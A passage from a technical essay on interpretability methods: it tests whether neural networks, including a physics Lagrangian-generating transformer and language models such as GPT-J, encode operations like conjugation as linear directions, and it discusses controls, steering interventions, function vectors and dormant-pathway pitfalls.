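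At the last layer, the internal vectors for questions involving the identity separated clearly from the rest along the first principal direction, whichever letter was the identity. So this concept did have something like a single direction. Todd and colleagues also found that changing the vectors along that direction altered the answers.

The results may differ because recognising the identity is more useful in the task with changing letters. For addition modulo 100, only 199 of the 10,000 possible questions (about 2%) involve the identity, so a special rule for it helps little. In the task with changing letters, recognising the identity solved 28.7% of the questions that the network could not answer by copying.

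The same study shows a limit of the difference-vector test. The networks did not place elements on circles, because a letter that means 3 in one list may mean 7 in the next. Any representation of inversion in such a network would have to depend on the rest of the list, so no fixed difference vector between two letters could represent it.

### Controls for classifiers

Kvinge and colleagues used linear classifiers, also called probes, to look for subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the even numbers in addition modulo 100. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the network's internal vector for each pair of inputs whether both inputs belonged to the subgroup.

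High accuracy on such a task can mean very little. If half the elements belong to the subgroup, both inputs do in a quarter of all pairs, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. If the subgroup has 20 of 100 elements, that classifier is right 96% of the time. Testing on new pairs doesn't solve this, because the pairs contain familiar elements and a classifier can memorise which ones belong to the subgroup.

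A control task measures how much of this the classifier can do without the concept. Kvinge and colleagues chose a random set of elements the same size as the subgroup and trained the same kind of classifier to recognise it. The random set has the same share of "yes" answers and gives the classifier the same opportunity to memorise, but it has no algebraic structure. Classifiers generally did substantially better on the real subgroups, especially in later layers.

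The result varied between training runs, even when the networks were equally accurate. Among transformers trained on permutations of five objects, the subgroup of even permutations was detectable in those that took more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not in those that took 20 to 50. A single trained network is therefore poor evidence of what networks of its kind learn.

A random set is still a weak control, much like random pairs in the alignment test. The even numbers are regularly spaced, and a network that represents numbers with waves may have one wave that separates even from odd. The odd numbers would be a stricter control because they form a set of the same size and spacing but aren't a subgroup, since two odd numbers add up to an even one. If the classifier recognised both sets equally well, it would be detecting regular spacing and not the property that makes the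 even numbers a subgroup.

The same idea gives a better test than measuring cosines for operations that reverse several directions. A researcher can fit a matrix that maps items to their partners, then check whether it gives the right partners for items left out of the fit. With five frequencies modulo 113, each number has ten coordinates, so the matrix has 100 entries. Five inverse pairs, used in both directions, normally determine all 100. The matrix should then give the right partner for each number in the other 51 pairs.

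As a control, the researcher gives every number a random partner and repeats the procedure. A matrix can also fit five random pairs perfectly, but it will fail on the rest, so success on the training pairs alone is not evidence that the network learned the operation. However, if the network used every frequency at equal strength, a matrix fitted to the true pairs would also fail on the rest, because knowing where some numbers go would reveal almost nothing about the others. HyperCube has the same problem unless the researcher already knows to try a transpose.

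For the Lagrangian model, a fitted matrix could clarify two results that the cosines leave ambiguous: the lack of a strong axis for scalars and the broad distribution for hypercharge. One would expect both results if conjugation reversed several directions, but also if the network had no consistent rule. A researcher could fit the matrix on some hypercharges and test it on the others, holding out each charge together with its opposite so that no test pair appeared in the fitting data. As a control, the researcher could repeat the procedure with each charge paired with a randomly chosen one, while still reversing colour and helicity. If only the true pairing carried over to new charges, the embeddings would contain a consistent rule for conjugation even without a shared axis. A regular change of tokens could also produce such a rule, so the researcher would still need the controls for surface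 edits.

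## Does the network use the direction it appears to have?

Cosines, shuffled partners and fitted matrices describe where a network's embeddings lie. Finding out which parts the later layers use requires changing the embeddings while the network runs. Such interventions have worked for several operations in language models, including one that turns words into their opposites. Koay and colleagues have begun to steer the Lagrangian model but have not reported an intervention on conjugation.

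### A direction that nothing reads

Suppose a toy network stores three numbers, A, B and C, for every field. A and C are both 1 if the hypercharge is positive and −1 if it is negative, and B is always 0. The output is C + 2B, which always equals the sign of the hypercharge.

A field with positive hypercharge is at (1, 0, 1) and its conjugate is at (−1, 0, −1). Every difference vector is (2, 0, 2) or its opposite, so the alignment is perfect. But half of the vector's squared length comes from A, which has no effect on the output. A researcher who measured only A would find equally high cosines along a direction the network never uses.

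The Lagrangian model may not use the fermion axis at its start marker. If the decoder takes a field's labels from the other positions, the axis is only a by-product.

### Four ways to change an embedding

Draw the estimated axis through the midpoint between items and partners, and let t be an item's position along it. If the operation is a reflection, the partner is at −t. The main interventions change t and leave the rest of the vector alone:

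| Intervention | New position on the axis | Expected result if the network uses the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Add a difference vector | t plus a fixed step | It writes the partner |
| Reflect the embedding | −t | It writes the partner |
| Swap one component between two runs | The other run's position | It writes the other run's value for that property |
| Remove the direction | 0 | It can't tell the item from its partner |

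To add a difference vector, the researcher averages the difference vectors of some pairs, runs the network on an item from a different pair, and adds the average at a chosen layer before the remaining layers run. This usually also moves the embedding slightly off the axis. With an involution, the researcher has to add the average on one side of the axis and subtract it on the other, whereas a reflection handles the sign automatically. For a swap, the researcher runs the second input and records its position on the axis, then runs the first input with that position in place of its own.

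The first three interventions test whether changing the direction is enough to change the output. Removing the direction tests whether the network needs it, which can give a different result. A network with two copies of the same information may perform just as well after a researcher removes one, even if it normally uses both.

A common control is a random direction of equal length, but this is a weak test in a large space. Fields vary along only a few directions, and a random direction in 1,024 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so adding it may have little effect on the later layers. The test is even weaker for removal, because removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/1,024 of a vector's squared length. A fairer control for adding is the difference between two unrelated real items, scaled to the same length. For removal, it is another direction along which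 the items vary as much.

The shuffled-partner control has a trap. If a researcher averages the difference vectors, shuffling the partners changes nothing:

average of (item − partner) = average item − average partner

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the items are paired, so shuffling the pairs gives the same direction. A real control needs an estimate that does depend on the pairing, such as the first principal direction of the difference vectors or the difference vector of a single mismatched pair.

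The same equation means that an average difference vector contains no information about individual partners, so the evidence for matching has to come from the output. The researcher should count how often the network writes the item's own partner, and separately how often it writes another member of the partner's class. Properties that the operation does not change should also stay the same in the output.

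### Capitals from one added vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked inside language models for the kind of vector arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". They translated the vector at each of GPT2-Medium's 24 layers into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19.

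The change came from a feedforward network, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that this network added at that layer. They then ran the model on meaningless text, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, and replaced the feedforward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector. Nothing in the text suggested capitals, so without the vector the model would continue the pattern with "China".

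With the vector, the right capital became the top word for 21.3% of countries. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for putting a verb in the past tense succeeded 7.8% of the time. These are good results for vectors that each came from a single example.

The average rank of the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd. It began as high as 10th presumably because "Beijing" is closely related to "China", and the same kind of closeness inflated scores on the king-and-queen test. Merullo and colleagues compared the intervention only with the unmodified model, so the experiment doesn't show what another vector of the same length would do. But the errors suggest that the vector meant more than "write a capital", which should have produced many more wrong capitals, such as "Vienna" for Armenia. Those errors were less common than cases where the intervention had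 no real effect, the most common failure at about 37% for countries.

Adding the capitalisation vector turned "brown" into "Brown", and subtracting it made words lowercase. A network that represents an involution on a single axis should behave this way.

The mechanism did not appear for relations in which several items share an answer, such as countries and their languages, and it was mostly absent for plural nouns. In GPT-J, a larger model, the intervention worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and the past tense.

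### Relations that need a matrix

Adding one vector is the simplest linear rule. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible one, mainly in GPT-J:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector for an item such as "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the last-layer vector that the model converts into the answer, such as "trumpet". W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a number that corrects the scale. To get W, the researchers calculated how much o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly, and averaged the result over eight examples. They did not fit W to the answers.

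They tried this on 47 relations, using only the facts that the model got right, about half of the roughly 11,000 they had collected. For 48% of the relations, the rule gave the same answer as the full model for most items. A rule that only added a vector matched the full model less often for every type of relation.

GPT-J could name the chief executives of some companies, but the linear rule often could not reproduce its answers. The rule had similar failures on the relation between tools and tasks. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model has learned such relations but does not encode them linearly. A failed alignment test, or even the lack of a working matrix, is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned an operation.

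A rule that predicts the answers still doesn't establish that the network uses it, so the researchers also ran it backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took o′, the answer vector for the guitarist Cat Stevens, and calculated the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. The researchers used it to compute an edit, Δs, which they added to the vector for Miles Davis. They counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction, and they report that such edits can control the output. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the direction than the match between predictions is, because W determined the edit before the researchers saw its effect.

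### Vectors that request an operation

A fixed vector can even carry out an involution, provided the later layers do the work. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that showed a model several examples of a task, such as words with their opposites:

1. Record the average output of each attention head over many prompts with correct examples.
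2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, put one head's recorded average in place of its output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest average rise over all tasks, and add up their recorded averages for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

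In GPT-J, 10 of the 448 heads were enough. The table gives accuracy over six tasks after the researchers added the vector about a third of the way through each model. They tested only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.

| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average of the whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with a function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
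| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) with a function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The shuffled examples are a demanding baseline because they still show what kind of answer is wanted. A list of English words with the wrong French translations still suggests that the answer is in French, which may be why GPT-J scored 39.1% without a function vector. To improve on that score, the vectors had to supply more specific information. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors often encode a task's typical answer words, but that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

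The vector for opposites worked in ordinary sentences too. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector for antonyms makes later layers look up the opposite of whatever word is present, so the same vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", which no fixed step between the words could do. Consistent with this lookup, the vector's effect fell sharply when the researchers added it in late layers, where little computation remained. An alignment test on "hot" and "cold" would not find this vector, since it represents the request for an operation rather than the operation's result, which a difference vector represents.

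### How well the results have held up

Researchers have since reused and extended the method. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads the same way on 37 of the original tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) adapts the extraction to prompts without examples, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies it to models that process both images and text.

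The limits have also become clearer. Word arithmetic works better with the concept lens that Feucht and colleagues built in 2025, which suggests that much of what a language model's vectors contain only interferes with the arithmetic. *FishBack* (2026) cites five studies to support its claim that adding vectors is fragile, since the effect depends on the layer, the strength and the input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric properties that predict when the method will fail.

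A single failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the direction. A researcher should try several layers and strengths, but choose among them using one set of pairs and report the result on another. Otherwise, the best of many attempts could look successful by chance.

Interventions also create states that the network never reaches on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the vector that results from adding a random direction. It extends the result to directions calculated as a difference of averages. The Lagrangian model has only 2,997 start-marker vectors for single fields in a 1,024-dimensional space, so an altered vector will almost always fall between them. The important measure in practice is its distance from the nearest real vector.

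### Success by the wrong route

Changing a direction can also make the output behave as if a property had changed, even when the network normally gets that property from somewhere else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen because the change activates what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

The toy network with coordinates A, B and C has one. Suppose a researcher searches for a direction that controls the output and finds (1, 1, 0), which weights A and B equally. Replacing the component along this direction in the field's run with the one from the conjugate's run changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output, C + 2B, flips from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, as if the network stored the sign in this direction.

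But the network gets the sign from C, which is still 1. A differs between the two runs but doesn't affect the output. B affects the output but is 0 in every ordinary run. The combined direction uses the information in A to push B away from 0. Removing the direction makes the output 0 for both fields, but so would removing a direction that the network really used, so this test doesn't expose the problem.

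Swapping A and B separately does expose this. Neither swap changes the output, because the output does not depend on A, and B is 0 in both runs. Swapping C alone flips the output.

Makelov and colleagues say only that a successful swap needs further evidence, and do not reject the method. Their objection is weaker against directions that come from difference vectors. In the toy network, the true difference vector is (2, 0, 2), so moving along it leaves the dormant coordinate, B, unchanged. The risk is greater when a researcher searches for whichever direction changes the output most. Whether a coordinate is dormant also depends on the inputs. B may be 0 whenever the network reads a single field, but still contribute to the computation when it reads a list of six.

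The difference vector has the opposite weakness, since it includes A, which doesn't affect the output. Researchers can instead start from the output's gradient, which measures how strongly each coordinate affects the output. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) obtains steering vectors from such gradients in a network that generates particle collisions. In the toy network, the gradient is (0, 2, 1), which leaves out A but includes B. The only coordinate in both the gradient and the difference vector is C, the one the network uses. Comparing the two is a quick check to run before any intervention.

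### An experiment on the Lagrangian model

The experiment below is a proposal; Koay and colleagues have not reported running it. It would test whether changing the encoder's output along the conjugation axis makes the decoder write the Lagrangian of the conjugate field. The group's steering results make a positive result plausible, but the abstract describing them gives no success rates and mentions no control directions.

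Every kinetic term contains both a field and its conjugate, so finding the conjugate's labels in the output doesn't show whether the network processed the input as the field or as its conjugate. The difference is which one has the DAGGER token. If the input is the left-handed quark with labels 3, 2 and 1/3, the network should write those labels without DAGGER and the opposite labels with it. If the input is the conjugate, DAGGER should go with 3, 2 and 1/3 instead.

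The researcher would first estimate the axis on some hypercharges and keep the others, together with their opposites, for testing. The decoder reads every position, so changing only the start marker may do nothing even if conjugation has a clear axis there. The experiment should therefore change different sets of vectors:

| Vectors changed | Change | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| All | Replace with the conjugate's | Whether the code works, since the output must be the conjugate's Lagrangian |
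| Start marker only | Replace with the conjugate's | Whether the decoder relies on the vector that the cosine test used |
| All except the start marker | Replace with the conjugate's | Whether the decoder can do without that vector |
| Start marker only | Reflect across the axis | Whether the axis is enough to produce any effect of the full replacement |
| All | Reflect each across the axis for its slot | Whether the decoder uses such an axis at any position |
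| Minus signs only | Insert or delete their vectors | Whether the decoder copies signs token by token |

A field and its conjugate often have different numbers of tokens. A researcher can add or delete encoder vectors to account for the difference, because a BART decoder receives them as a set, with no separate record of their order.

The fermion axis in the published test would be a by-product for single fields if replacing the whole start-marker vector had no effect and the decoder wrote the conjugate's Lagrangian whenever all the other vectors came from the conjugate. The network could still use a similar axis at other positions, so the experiment reflects the vectors there too. If only inserting and deleting minus signs worked, the network would probably be treating conjugation as a change of notation.

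A partial conjugation is perhaps the most likely result, because the fermion axis lines up well with colour and helicity but poorly with hypercharge. Reflecting the quark might produce a right-handed antitriplet that still has a hypercharge of 1/3 instead of −1/3. The researcher should score each label separately, because a count of correct Lagrangians would record this result as a failure and hide which labels changed correctly.

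Several control directions are worth including:

- The difference between two random fields, scaled to the same length, shows how much any realistic change disturbs the output.
- The direction between fields that differ only in helicity shows whether the conjugation axis does anything more than switch left and right.
- The first principal direction of the shuffled pairs' difference vectors shows whether the true pairing improves the estimate.

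Accuracy may be too coarse to detect small effects. A more sensitive measure is the probability the decoder gives to each Lagrangian's token at the first place where the two Lagrangians differ. For coloured fields, this is normally just after an SU3 token, where one Lagrangian has a 3 and the other has a minus sign. Later terms are not independent evidence, because once the decoder has written a field's labels, it can copy them from its own earlier output.

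None of this requires training, only 1,998 short runs for each row of the table and each control.

### Do a field and its conjugate give the same theory?

A behavioural check doesn't require access to the network's internal vectors. Which member of a conjugate pair is called the field is only a convention, so replacing a field with its conjugate in the input should leave the theory unchanged. The researcher would have the network generate a Lagrangian from each version of the input, swap the field and its conjugate in one Lagrangian by moving the DAGGER marks, and compare the terms. The comparison would ignore the order of the terms and the identification numbers, and would count a term as equal to its own conjugate.

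This check is nearly worthless for single fields, because the network saw all of them in training. Longer lists are more informative, and the network's mistakes are the most informative, because two correct answers agree whatever the network has learned. If a network treats conjugation as a rule and omits a term for one list, it should also omit the matching term for the conjugated list.

Some disagreement would have other causes. Koay and colleagues found that the order of the input fields, which has no physical meaning, can also change the output. On the simplified Standard Model, the best order scored 0.77 out of 1 and the average order 0.74. The rate at which two orders of the same list disagree is therefore a fair baseline. If conjugating a field caused no more disagreement than reordering the list, the network would be treating conjugation about as consistently as it treats order.

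The group's second network provides a stricter test because its training inputs had no negative hypercharges, and so left out one member of each charged pair. It still produced 89.9% of the Lagrangians perfectly on the kind of test data used for the first network. By a rough calculation, only about a quarter of the lists in that data have no negative hypercharge, so the network must handle most of the conjugates missing from its training inputs. However, it had produced negative hypercharges in its outputs during training, and the task may require only copying a minus sign from input to output.
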